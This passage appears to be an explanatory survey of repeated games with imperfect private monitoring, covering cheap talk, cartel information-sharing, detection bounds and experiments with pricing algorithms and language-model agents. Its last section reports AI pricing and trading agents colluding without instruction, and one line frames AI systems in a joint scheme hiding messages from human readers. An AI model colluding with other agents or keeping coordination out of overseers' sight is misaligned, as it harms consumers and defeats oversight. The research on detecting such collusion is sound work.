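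The two-state strategy gives its partners the same expected payoff however they play, so permanent defectors do as well against it as anyone else. Against other defectors, they do better than two-state players, who sometimes cooperate by mistake or before noticing whom they face. A few defectors therefore earn slightly more than average and multiply until they take over. A few cooperators could not take over a population of permanent defectors in the same way, because they would earn less than the rest.

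Heller proves that no belief-free equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, apart from permanent defection, meets even a very weak standard of stability. The same holds for review strategies, including the kind that Sugaya uses. Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria fail too, because their players randomise between plans that include permanent defection.

Other results suggest a trade-off between robustness to changes in signals and robustness to changes in opponents' behaviour. Heller cites a 2013 theorem by Sugaya and Takahashi that, generically, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how signals work. Heller concludes that defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is robust both to such changes and to small changes in how potential opponents behave. Some cooperative equilibria are evolutionarily stable when players' signals are strongly correlated, because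 they can give players strict incentives to punish. Whether a new construction could make cooperation stable with independent signals and no communication remains open.

This argument is strongest where successful strategies spread by imitation or selection. Two fixed partners who have reached a belief-free equilibrium have no strict incentive either to leave it or to stay.

### Knowledge and complexity

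Players must also know how accurate their signals are. In the worked example, raising the error rate from 5 to 10 per cent raises the correct switching probability from 0.139 to 0.185. A player that underestimates its own error rate therefore punishes too rarely, and its partner does best by always defecting.

Players can overcome some of this ignorance by learning. In *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games* by Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020), the players do not know the true state of the world and receive only noisy private signals. The folk theorem still holds for generic signal distributions, in equilibria that remain optimal whatever the true state is. Over time each player learns the state, learns that the others have learned it, and so on. But the players begin with a correct model of the signals that each state would produce, and they are patient enough to spend many rounds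 learning.

The constructions vary widely in complexity. In the two-state strategy, a player only has to remember its current state and randomize with the right odds. Sugaya's equilibrium requires players to send messages through long runs of actions, keep records over whole phases and estimate what others have seen. The main text of the 2011 paper illustrates the argument for a two-player prisoner's dilemma with extra means of communication, and leaves the full proof to 38 supplementary sections. A long proof does not by itself make a strategy hard to follow, but this one also requires every player to expect the others to use the same code and rules for correcting errors. The theorem does not show how players who cannot talk would agree on them.

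## Does communication between the partners solve the problem?

Players who can talk can turn their private signals into a shared history. After each round, they all simultaneously announce what they saw. They can then use this shared record to decide when to start or end a punishment, so nobody has to guess what the others saw. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because sending them does not directly lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything.

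A record of the partners' announcements helps only if the announcements are true. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, points out that this is hard to ensure, because each player's signal is seen only by that player and the others have no precise evidence to expose a lie.

### Why a player might lie

Suppose two players agree to defect for several rounds whenever either of them announces a bad signal. In equilibrium, a player that receives a bad signal knows that its partner cooperated and that announcing the signal would start a punishment that hurts both, so it does better to announce a good signal. If both players reason this way, neither ever reports a bad signal, and either can defect without being punished.

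Suppose instead that a player must compensate its partner whenever the partner reports a bad signal. The partner now gains from every bad report, so it will invent them. The player then owes compensation whether or not it cooperates, so it has no reason to cooperate.

Under both rules, a player's report changes its own payoff. The players could avoid this if A's report lowered only B's continuation payoff and B's report lowered only A's. Neither player would then gain by lying, but there is no third player to receive what the punished player loses. With the standard payoffs and a 5 per cent error rate, a bad report must lower a player's payoff by 1/0.9, or about 1.11 rounds' worth of cooperation, to deter defection. False alarms occur in 5 per cent of rounds, so each player loses 0.056 per round and averages 0.94. The two-state equilibrium of the previous section reaches the same payoff without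 communication.

### Reports that affect only others

A third player makes it possible to punish without waste, because what one player loses can go to another while the reporter's payoff stays the same. Suppose that defecting still gains a player 1, and that each of three players receives a separate signal about each of the others. They could agree on these transfers:

| Who reports a bad signal | About whom | Who pays | Who receives |
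|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | C |
| B | C | C | A |
| C | A | A | B |

A player's report doesn't affect what that player pays or receives, so each is willing to tell the truth. A player that cooperates pays after 5 per cent of rounds and receives a payment just as often, so false alarms cost it nothing on average. As with public signals, the players can make these transfers through later play instead of money.

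Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, prove folk theorems on this principle. The theorems require that, for any two players, the other players' signals reveal a deviation by either and show which of the two deviated. Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, adds that almost all signal structures meet this condition if there are enough signals. When each player has two actions, the players outside the pair need at least three possible combinations of signals.

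### Reports that come late

Compte (1998) shows in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* that players can also reduce the losses from false alarms by keeping their signals to themselves for a block of rounds and then announcing them all together. Obara traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce.

An extreme version is easy to calculate. Suppose A's signal is bad with probability 0.1 if B cooperates and 0.4 if B defects, and the players punish B only if every signal that A reports for the block is bad. One defection makes that four times as likely, two make it sixteen times as likely, and so on. A punishment that just deters a single defection therefore deters several as well. With such a punishment, false alarms cost B a third of a round's payoff, but B bears this cost once per block instead of once per round. Leaving aside discounting within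 the block, the results are:

| Rounds between reports | B's average payoff | Size of punishment, in rounds of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 333 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 33,333 |

Longer blocks waste less but require the partners to be far more patient. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, all future cooperation is worth only nine rounds of cooperation now, so even a two-round block is too long. At δ = 0.99 it is worth 99 rounds, which is enough for a two-round block but not a three-round one.

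As with Matsushima's review strategies, B must not find out during the block how the test is going, so Compte assumes that signals are essentially independent. Obara explains that even a slight correlation can be a serious obstacle, because the blocks must keep getting longer to approach full efficiency.

Obara's own theorem uses the correlation between the players' signals to check their reports. The players compare B's reported signal with the others' reports and give B a bad mark with a probability that depends on how well the reports fit together. They choose these probabilities so that an honest cooperator is equally likely to get a bad mark whatever its own signal was. B therefore can't learn from its signals how its test is going, and defecting or lying makes a bad mark more likely. The method also works with two players.

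Sugaya's theorem requires weaker conditions on the signals. If two players' reports are very unlikely to occur together, neither player can tell which of them is more suspicious, so both defect for a long time. This discourages lying even though the players can't identify the liar.

| Theorem | Number of players | Main condition on signals |
|---|---|---|
| Matsushima and Kandori | 3 or more | The remaining players' signals can tell any two players' deviations apart |
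| Compte | 3 or more | Signals are independent, and two separate groups of other players can each detect a player's deviation |
| Obara | 2 or more | Others' signals can check both the actions and the reports of at least one player |
| Sugaya | 2 or more | For each player, someone else's signals can identify its actions |

Compte shows that two players can almost always approximate an efficient outcome, although he does not obtain a full folk theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, almost all signal structures satisfy Sugaya's condition if each player can receive two signals, such as good and bad. His general theorem without communication requires eight signals per player.

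Sugaya's result also covers partners who see only whether their joint project succeeded or failed. Radner, Myerson and Maskin found a loss in such a partnership. Sugaya attributes this loss to their allowing only strategies based on public signals.

In the theorems of Compte and of Matsushima and Kandori, players tell the truth because lying would not change their payoffs. A player with even a slight private reason to lie would therefore do so, a difficulty Barton raises for equilibria based on indifference. In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2024), McLean, Obara and Postlewaite construct equilibria without this weakness. In these equilibria, a player loses at least a fixed amount if it takes the wrong action or sends a false message that changes later play. They prove a folk theorem for such equilibria in games where the players'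 combined reports can reveal a deviation and who was responsible. The theorem also requires the harshest punishment to be strictly optimal for the player who suffers it, as mutual defection is in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When comparing reports reveals a defection

According to Sugaya's later theorem, very patient players can usually cooperate without talk, but talk can still matter at a fixed level of patience. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) cites Awaya and Krishna (2016) among those who show that firms may need communication to collude if they monitor one another poorly. For a fixed discount factor, Awaya and Krishna find conditions under which cheap talk lets a cartel come close to full collusion, while every equilibrium without talk falls short of that.

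Talk helps in their model because two reports can reveal together what neither signal reveals alone. A small example shows how:

| | Both signals good | Both signals bad | Signals differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| **One defects** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In this example, each player's signal is good half the time, whatever anyone does. Without communication, neither player can respond to the other's defection, so both always defect. If they announce their signals, they can punish each other whenever the signals differ. The signals are 25 times as likely to differ after a defection as after mutual cooperation, so the formula for joint punishment gives each player a payoff of 1 − 1/24, or about 0.96. The arrangement works at any discount factor δ above about 0.69.

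The players also have a strict incentive to report honestly. A cooperator with a bad signal is 98 per cent sure that its partner has one too, so a false report would almost certainly start a punishment. A defector cannot protect itself by lying, because whatever it reports, its partner's signal will differ half the time.

The example relies on signals that normally agree and stop agreeing when someone cheats. Firms' sales can behave like this if they all depend on the same demand. If cheating left the correlation unchanged, comparing reports would help much less.

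### News that passes through others

In a large group, players may be able to watch and talk to only a few others. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who see their neighbours' actions without error but can message only those neighbours. A folk theorem holds for every suitable payoff table if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one player leaves the others connected.

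If players A, B and C are connected in a line with B in the middle, C hears about A only from B. B can hide a defection by A, or invent one. B may want to invent one because players who carry out a punishment receive a reward afterward. In a ring, news can travel in both directions, so no single player controls it.

In Benso's model, players pass on the defector's name, the date and a random number that serves as an authentication key. They can expose a liar who contradicts information the liar is known to have received, or who reports a defection before news of it could have reached them.

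The protocol is slow. It takes (n − 3)(2n − 3) rounds when the longest loop in the network has n players, which is 119 rounds for a ring of ten. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, a payoff 119 rounds away counts for less than a hundred-thousandth as much as the same payoff today. The proof also covers only deviations by one player at a time, not two players lying together.

Laclau's *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2012) studies games in which players can talk to everyone but each sees only its own payoff, which depends on its own actions and its neighbours'. A folk theorem holds in this setting if and only if no two players have the same neighbours. If two players did, a defection by either would affect the same players, and their reports might not be enough to identify the defector.

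### What cartels told one another

Cartels use communication to do more than detect cheating. Levenstein and Suslow, in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, say it also helps cartels agree on terms, enforce them and keep new competitors out.

The producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, had to agree on terms first. Two of them, Ajinomoto and Sewon, proposed exclusive geographic markets, but Archer Daniels Midland persuaded the cartel to give each firm a sales quota instead. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, model quota agreements among firms that cannot see one another's prices or sales. They derive conditions for an equilibrium in which firms truthfully report their sales and then pay one another based on the reports. The equilibrium's properties fit the lysine, citric acid and vitamin cartels well.

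Such payments can replace a price war, but they give a firm that has sold too much a reason to underreport its sales, so the agreement must also give it a reason to report truthfully.

American sugar refiners in the 1920s and 1930s shared information through a trade association, the Sugar Institute. Sugaya and Wolitzky count Genesove and Mullin's 2001 study of the industry as a successful application of the view that openness helps cartels. The refiners standardised their business practices, which made secret price cuts easier to see. At their meetings they interpreted the rules, explained conduct that others might mistake for cheating, and discussed whether anyone had cheated. Some members cheated, which the basic theory does not predict, but the others retaliated only mildly.

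These cases are good evidence that cartels find talk useful, but weaker evidence for any particular theorem, because the firms also negotiated, made payments and applied other pressures.

### When partners do better knowing less

Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed around a calculator into which each secretly entered its own sales. They could see only the final total, so each firm could work out its own market share but not anyone else's. Makers of plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene gave their figures to a trusted intermediary, which returned only aggregate statistics.

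Sugaya and Wolitzky explain this secrecy by arguing that information helps a cartel detect cheating and adjust its prices to market conditions, but also helps each member choose the most profitable time to cheat.

They study firms that divide up a market by agreeing to stay out of each other's home territories. Suppose that keeping to the agreement is worth 1 per round to a firm. Invading a rival's territory would gain it 1 when demand there is weak and 3 when demand is strong, with each equally likely. A firm that doesn't know the level of demand expects to gain 2 by invading, and stays out if δ is at least 2/3. A firm that does know can choose to invade when demand is strong, so deterring it requires a δ of at least 3/4.

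In the model, firms learn about current demand from their rivals' past prices and sales. Hiding this information makes the agreement easier to sustain because a firm notices when a rival enters its home market and can set the right price at home without knowing about demand elsewhere. If either condition fails, the cartel has to weigh the benefits of information against the temptation to cheat. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, the best amount of information is higher when firms are more patient and lower when demand is more persistent.

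More accurate public signals cannot hurt players in this way if they act only on public information, because they can agree to respond as if the signals were noisier. But nobody can make a firm ignore what it learns from private signals. The evidence that real cartels chose secrecy for this reason is only suggestive. Sugaya and Wolitzky find several cartels that both divided markets and shared coarse data, but only a weak statistical link between the two practices.

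*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a bidding ring whose members kept the planned winning bid secret from the firms that were supposed to lose when they worried about defection. A firm that wanted to cheat did not know how far to undercut the winner, so it risked breaking the agreement and still losing the auction.

An intermediary can also choose what each firm learns. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) consider a third party's pricing algorithm that observes demand or costs and discloses information selectively to maximise the firms' joint profit. The best policy, "upper censorship", reveals the state of the market below some cutoff and conceals it above. Tomala's *Perfect communication equilibria in repeated games with imperfect monitoring* derives a folk theorem for private monitoring in which players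 communicate through a mediator. McLean and colleagues note that a mediator is more flexible than direct talk and that weaker conditions on the signals are then sufficient.

### The costs of talking

Messages can expose the people who send them. Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, distinguishes two ways to find a cartel: by observing how the firms coordinate or by observing the results. Authorities have caught some cartels the first way, such as when a member or an employee came forward. A partner can therefore betray the rest using the same records that help them check one another. AI systems in a joint scheme would run the same risk if humans could read their messages.

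Awaya and Krishna note that antitrust laws in many countries restrict communication among firms on the premise that less talk means less collusion. But according to *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020), firms can usually exchange aggregate figures legally, perhaps through a third party, because authorities assume that collusion is difficult when nobody can identify the firm that cut its price. The graphite cartel's calculator is a reason to doubt that assumption.

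A partner's message also reveals little about its conduct if nothing can confirm it. The experimental study *Communication and Market Sharing* distinguishes "hard" information about past conduct, which the parties can in principle verify, from "soft" statements about future plans. Soft statements can help players settle on one of several equilibria, but they don't help anyone detect a defection. Even a report about the past is uninformative if the same answer benefits the speaker whatever it did and no other signal bears on the report. Partners will claim to have cooperated whether or not they did, so the claim gives the others no reason to treat defectors and cooperators differently.

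## How accurate and how prompt must detection be?

Most of the folk theorems described so far fix the quality of the signals and let the players be as patient as necessary. Actual players have a fixed level of patience, so whether they can cooperate depends on how accurate their signals are and how soon the signals arrive.

### A ceiling set by the signals

In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a bound that holds in every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy signals, whether those signals are public or private. For any player and any way of deviating,

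gain ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

The gain from a deviation is what it would add to the player's average payoff if nobody reacted. With the standard payoffs, defecting instead of cooperating adds 1 to the player's payoff in any round. The gain from always defecting therefore equals the share of rounds in which the player was supposed to cooperate, with earlier rounds counting for more.

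Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. The change in each signal's probability is divided by its probability without the deviation, and the result is squared. Detectability is the average of these squares, weighted by the signals' probabilities without the deviation. Statisticians call it the chi-squared divergence. If a signal about a player is right 60 per cent of the time, a defection lowers the probability of a good signal from 0.6 to 0.4, a change of one third, and raises that of a bad signal from 0.4 to 0.6, a change of one half. Detectability is then 0.6 × 1/9 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/6. For a signal that is right 95 per cent of the time, it is about 17.

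Payoff variance is how much a player's payoff varies over the course of the game in equilibrium. It matters because a signal deters a player only if the player's later payoffs depend on that signal. A player sure to receive 1 in every round would lose nothing after a bad signal, so permanent cooperation cannot be an equilibrium when signals are noisy.

The proof has three steps:

1. If defecting in some round does not pay, the player's continuation payoff must vary with that round's signals. The harder the defection is to detect, the more it must vary. Its variance has to be at least ((1 − δ)/δ)² × gain²/detectability.
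2. This variation must eventually appear in what the player actually receives. Postponing it by a round makes the required variance larger by a factor of 1/δ. Since payoffs are bounded, the players cannot postpone it forever.
3. Adding up these requirements over all rounds gives a relation between the average gain, detectability and the variance of payoffs, which rearranges to the bound.

The square root in the bound reflects this averaging over rounds. An equilibrium can attach a heavy punishment to defection in one round by making much of later play depend on that round, but later play then depends less on all the others. Earlier bounds, derived for each history separately, grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, δ/(1 − δ) grows by a factor of 11, but the limit on the gain grows by a factor of only 3.3 if nothing else changes.

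To cover private signals, Sugaya and Wolitzky imagine a neutral mediator who sees all the signals and privately tells each player what to do, while the players see none of them. This arrangement allows at least as many outcomes as any other way of distributing the same signals, so any outcome that is impossible with the mediator is also impossible when each player sees only its own signal. If the mediator has to rely on the players to report their signals, a tighter bound applies, because a player can then misreport as well as defect.

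### The bound in the prisoner's dilemma

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the theorem to the standard payoffs, with one signal about each player that is right with probability π. The two players' average payoff is at most the larger of 1/2 and

1 − (1/5) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)².

| Chance that a signal is right | Ceiling at δ = 0.9 | Ceiling at δ = 0.99 | Ceiling at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
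| 80% | 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 60% | 0.87 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 55% | 0.5 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| 51% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The value of 0.5 arises because the simplified formula limits only how often both players cooperate in the same round, and players who take turns cooperating would average 0.5. Adding the original bounds for the two players gives a stricter limit. Neither player ever cooperates in any equilibrium if δ/(1 − δ) times the detectability of a defection is below 1/5. At δ = 0.99, this rules out all cooperation when signals are right 51 per cent of the time.

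These numbers are only upper bounds, because permanent defection is an equilibrium at any accuracy and the mediator in the proof removes the difficulty of coordinating on private signals. At π = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, the upper bound is 0.87, but if the signals are private, even tit-for-tat punishes too weakly to deter defection.

The ceiling shows how patience and accuracy trade off, because it depends almost entirely on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ. For weak signals, detectability grows with the square of the signal's advantage over a coin toss. If partners' signals are right 52 per cent of the time instead of 54, 1 − δ must therefore be a quarter as large to give the same ceiling. If δ is the chance that the game continues, their relationship has to last four times as long on average.

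Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse for public signals that are separate and independent for each player. If the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ is large enough, and no signal is too rare, the players can reach almost any payoffs that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the stage game. The gap between the two results is wide. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds, players need a ratio of at least 2 to average 0.9 each, but the converse guarantees that payoff only when the ratio is at least about 340.

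### Certain but late

Suppose now that a partner is sure to discover a defection, but only after some time. It follows grim trigger and starts to defect k rounds after the first defection. The defector receives 2 in each of those k rounds and 0 afterwards, for an average of 2(1 − δᵏ). Cooperating is worth 1, so defection does not pay as long as

δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

| Discount factor | Longest detection lag that still deters defection |
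|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 round |
| 0.8 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 6 rounds |
| 0.95 | 13 rounds |
| 0.99 | 68 rounds |

The reaction to a defection must come before discounting has cut the value of a payoff by half. Dividing time into shorter rounds does not relax this condition, because a one-month lag then contains more rounds, each with a discount factor closer to 1, and the total discount over the month stays the same.

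The more an agent gains by defecting, the sooner its partners must react to deter it. If defecting gains g per round instead of 1, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ g/(1 + g). At δ = 0.9, partners must react within two rounds to deter a defector that gains 3 per round. If it gains more than 9, even a reaction in the next round is too late.

Partners do not have to catch every defection, as long as they never punish a cooperator by mistake. Suppose that a player detects each defection by the next round with probability d, and then stops cooperating for good. A single defection gains the defector 1 today but ends all later cooperation with probability d, so it is not worthwhile if d is at least (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, catching one defection in nine is enough. A player that defects in every round then has nine rounds on average before its partner reacts, compared with the six rounds that a fixed lag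 allows. Unpredictable detection deters more than a fixed lag because it may come early, when the defector has most to lose.

### When quick reactions do harm

When detection is certain, partners always do better to react sooner, but when evidence is noisy they may react before they have learned enough. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which players' actions are fixed, and a shorter delay before players receive accumulated information. Their effects differ under imperfect monitoring, where a longer delay can make cooperation easier. This is why the end-of-block reports in the previous section made false alarms less damaging.

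A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Two players see one public reading of their joint result, with random, normally distributed noise. If one of them defects for a day, the day's reading falls by one standard deviation of the noise. Over longer periods, the effect of defecting grows in proportion to time but the noise grows only with its square root, so the evidence becomes clearer. The players have the standard payoffs per day and a discount factor of 0.99 per day. At the end of each period they check the reading, and if it is below a cutoff they both defect forever. With the best cutoff for each case, the results are:

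| How often players can act and react | Effect of a defection on the reading, in standard deviations | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times a day | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10 times a day | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Once a day | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Every 10 days | 3.2 | above 0.99 |
| Every 70 days | 8.4 | 0 |

With twenty decisions a day, each reading contains so little information that a cutoff low enough to avoid frequent false alarms would hardly ever catch a defector. With 70 days between decisions, the reading is almost conclusive, but by then a defector has already gained more than punishment can take away.

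Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, prove that such a collapse is general in markets where two firms sell the same product. Collusion is impossible if noisy information arrives continuously without sudden events, the firms can respond to it quickly, and the signals show only total supply. Payments between the firms do not help, for the same reason as in a partnership where the partners see only success or failure. Collusion is impossible even in a version of the model where an observer could tell at a glance from the price whether the firms were colluding.

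As with review strategies, agreeing to wait for more evidence does not solve the firms' problem if they can see how the test is going and change their output in the meantime. Each firm would overproduce at the start, partly because it expects its rival to help avoid a price war by cutting back if early prices are low.

Sudden events have a different effect. Suppose that accidents happen on average once in ten days if both players cooperate and four times if one defects. However short the interval, an accident is about four times as likely after a defection, so the players can respond to each one and still average about 2/3. Now suppose the events are successes, which happen on average four times in ten days if both cooperate and once if one defects. A day without a success is only 1.35 times as likely when someone defects, which is too weak a sign of defection to justify punishment. Ten days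 without one are 20 times as likely, so players who judge each other every ten days can average 0.95. Sannikov and Skrzypacz report that Pearce and colleagues found the same contrast. Players who act very often can sustain limited cooperation when the events are bad news, but none when they are good news.

The collapse under frequent reactions is consistent with the general bound. As rounds get shorter, detectability and 1 − δ shrink together, so their ratio hardly changes. In the example with the public reading, the ceiling stays above 0.99 however often the players act. Cooperation collapses because the players have one joint signal and punish each other together, not because they have too little information in total. With a separate signal for each player, sufficiently patient players can cooperate even if they act very often.

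The lysine cartel's history fits this account. Its members first tried to hold the market price at a target, and when the price fell they blamed one another without being able to prove who had overproduced. They succeeded after adopting a system in which their trade association collected each firm's output figures every month, and any firm that had sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that this system both showed which firms had overproduced and pooled the information over a month.

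Experimental evidence supports part of the theory. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had subjects act as competing firms with noisy price information, and varied how long the subjects had to wait before changing their output. Being able to react quickly should make collusion easier under perfect monitoring, but it did not when monitoring was imperfect.

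### Larger groups

In a large group, each member's conduct has little effect on any overall result. Suppose that players accidentally do the opposite of what they intend 5 per cent of the time, and that a player who tries to defect gains the equivalent of one round of cooperation. The group can count the defections in each round and punish everyone if at least a fifth of its members defected, or it can check one random member in each round and punish only that member if it defected. The table shows how large the punishment must be, in rounds of cooperation lost, to deter defection.

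| Members | Punish everyone | Check one member at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 11 |
| 20 | 21 | 22 |
| 50 | about 2,200 | 56 |
| 100 | about 3.3 million | 111 |

All future cooperation is worth 99 rounds at δ = 0.99 and 999 rounds at δ = 0.999. Random checks can therefore sustain cooperation in a group of 50 at δ = 0.99, while collective punishment cannot, even at δ = 0.999. A lower threshold would allow smaller collective punishments but produce more false alarms. In the group of 100, punishing everyone after ten defections requires a punishment of only 33 rounds, but false alarms then eliminate 94 per cent of the value of cooperation.

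Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove that this difference is general when players' actions are somewhat noisy and their strategies depend only on public signals. Let N be the number of players and K the amount of information the public signal contains about their joint actions. If (1 − δ)N/K is very large, players do little better than if they ignored the future. If (1 − δ)N log(N)/K is very small, a folk theorem holds with random audits, in which the group checks a fixed number of members each round and everyone sees the results. A group that doubles in size therefore needs roughly twice as much information, or half the discount rate. More elaborate uses of the same amount of information can improve only slightly on random audits.

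If members always punish one another together, the required patience grows exponentially with the size of the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that a large group can sustain contributions to a common project more easily by checking a few members at random than by watching the total.

Pai and colleagues obtain a limit that also covers private signals. They borrow a condition from computer science, differential privacy, which researchers developed to protect individuals whose records are in a database. Signals meet the condition with parameters ε and γ if a change in one player's action changes the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε, plus or minus γ. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, no player in any round of an equilibrium can then gain more than

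(δ/(1 − δ)) × (ε + γ)

by switching to a different action in that round.

If players learn the actions of k randomly chosen members out of n, the condition holds with ε = 0 and γ = k/n. With one check among 1,000 members and δ = 0.9, the greatest possible gain is 0.009. If defecting always gains a third of the full range of payoffs, as it does with the standard payoffs, each player can cooperate at most 2.7 per cent of the time. At δ = 0.999, the limit on the gain rises to 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. In this theorem, cooperation fails in large groups because their members are not patient enough for the size of the group.

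Two properties of differential privacy make the result hard to avoid. First, players who combine several differentially private signals, such as a noisy price and a noisy count of actions, still have a differentially private signal, although with larger values of ε and γ. Second, no analysis of a signal can reveal more about one player than the condition allows. A more capable analyst can get closer to this limit but cannot exceed it, so a large group that needs more deterrence has to collect different evidence.

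### Paying to look

So far the players have received their signals without effort. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2004) studies players who have only a noisy private signal unless they give up some payoff to observe the others' actions in that round without error. Players cannot see whether someone else has looked, so they cannot directly punish a player who hasn't.

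Grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation when checking on a partner lowers a player's own payoff. If a player expects its partner to cooperate, it learns nothing new by checking, so it doesn't check, and the partner can defect unnoticed. Randomising does not automatically solve the problem. In belief-free equilibria, a player's best choices do not depend on what its partner has done, so it still has no reason to check.

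Miyagawa and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which players do look, with three kinds of rounds:

1. In a *cooperation* round, players usually cooperate but defect with a small probability, so that there is something to observe. After they have acted, a public lottery decides whether they should all look at one another's actions. If they do, a player caught defecting faces a chance of punishment that is just large enough to cancel its gain.
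2. An *examination* round may follow. A lottery selects one player, who must show through its action whether a particular other player cooperated. A player that did not look does not know the right answer.
3. In a *report* round, another player, whose free signal gives some indication of the answer, approves or disapproves of it through its own action. Approval raises the examined player's later payoffs, and disapproval lowers them.

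With this scheme, the folk theorem holds for any finite loss of payoff from looking, because patient players need to look only rarely. As a rough calculation, suppose that a round of cooperation is worth 1 to a player and each look reduces the player's payoff by 10. At δ = 0.99, catching one defection in 99 is enough to deter cheating, so players can look once every 99 rounds and lose about 0.1 per round. At δ = 0.9, they must look once every nine rounds and lose about 1.1 per round, which is more than cooperation is worth. The examinations reduce payoffs further.

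The scheme also needs a public lottery, and most of its players are indifferent between the actions they are supposed to choose, as in belief-free equilibria. Its most important assumption is that a player who inspects the others sees exactly what they did. The theorem does not apply if a partner can hide a defection from every practical inspection.

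## How do present AI agents detect and answer one another's defections?

The theorems assume players who work out what their signals mean and choose the best response. The behavior of present AI agents comes from training, so only experiments and incidents can show whether they notice a partner's defection and how they respond.

### Pricing algorithms

Economists first studied this question with pricing algorithms. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano and co-authors (2021) simulated a market adapted from Green and Porter's model. The algorithms learned by trial and error, could not communicate, and had not been instructed to collude. Given enough time, they learned to keep prices high and to answer a low price with a temporary price war that was harsh at first and then faded. As in Green and Porter's model, weak demand could start a price war even when no algorithm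 had defected.

A later study of more advanced systems, by Fish and colleagues (2024), found that pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude (cited in Rose, Cullen and colleagues, *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, 2026). Dou and colleagues (2025) found collusion among AI trading agents (cited in Mohsin and Rahman, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, 2026).

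Economists disagree about how to interpret high prices set by algorithms. The threat of a price war may keep prices high, but an algorithm may also charge a high price because it never learned that a lower one would be more profitable, in which case a rival could undercut it without being punished. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence that the algorithms detect defections. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to make one algorithm cut its price and watch how the others respond.

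### Language models in repeated games

Researchers can test language models more directly by having them play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 games with five commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. In each game, two copies of the same model played ten rounds. The prompt described a criminal interrogation. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received no penalty and its partner received 10. Both players saw the full history of moves and knew the tenth round was the last.

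The experimenters multiplied all the penalties by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, although in theory it should make no difference because it leaves the incentives unchanged. The size of the effect depended on the language of the prompt. Every prompt also told the player either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. A partner that had measured a model's behavior at one level of stakes could therefore be badly wrong about its behavior at another.

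Earlier studies cited by Han and colleagues found that models differ in how readily they retaliate and forgive. In Han and colleagues' own experiment, a model's last move generally predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did.

Such inertia weakens the immediate response to a defection but can also prolong it. Suppose, with the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9, that a partner is 20 percentage points less likely to cooperate if the player has just defected, and 60 points less likely if the partner itself has just defected. A single defection immediately gains the player 1. The player then loses 0.36 in the next round, and 0.78 in total as the partner's inertia carries the effect into later rounds, so defecting is still worthwhile. If the first figure were 30 points, the total loss would be 1.17, enough to deter a single defection. The average result that an agent's own moves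 matter more than its partner's does not show which case applies.

Ten rounds are also too few to identify most strategies. Two tit-for-tat players that start by cooperating make the same moves as two players that always cooperate, so one cannot tell from their games whether either would retaliate. Han and colleagues therefore report only which simple rule each player's moves most resemble.

Random errors would help reveal a partner's strategy, because an accidental defection shows how the partner reacts. Han and colleagues tested their method for recognising strategies on artificial games with such errors, where its accuracy fell from 98.5 to 93.6 per cent. The language models played without deliberate noise. The closest equivalent was that the software recorded a defection when a model gave three unreadable answers in a row, which the experimenters allowed for at most 2 per cent of decisions.

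Few experiments have given language models false or private signals in repeated games, so there is little evidence on whether the models would overlook a first bad signal, as many human subjects did, or on how they would judge what a partner had seen.

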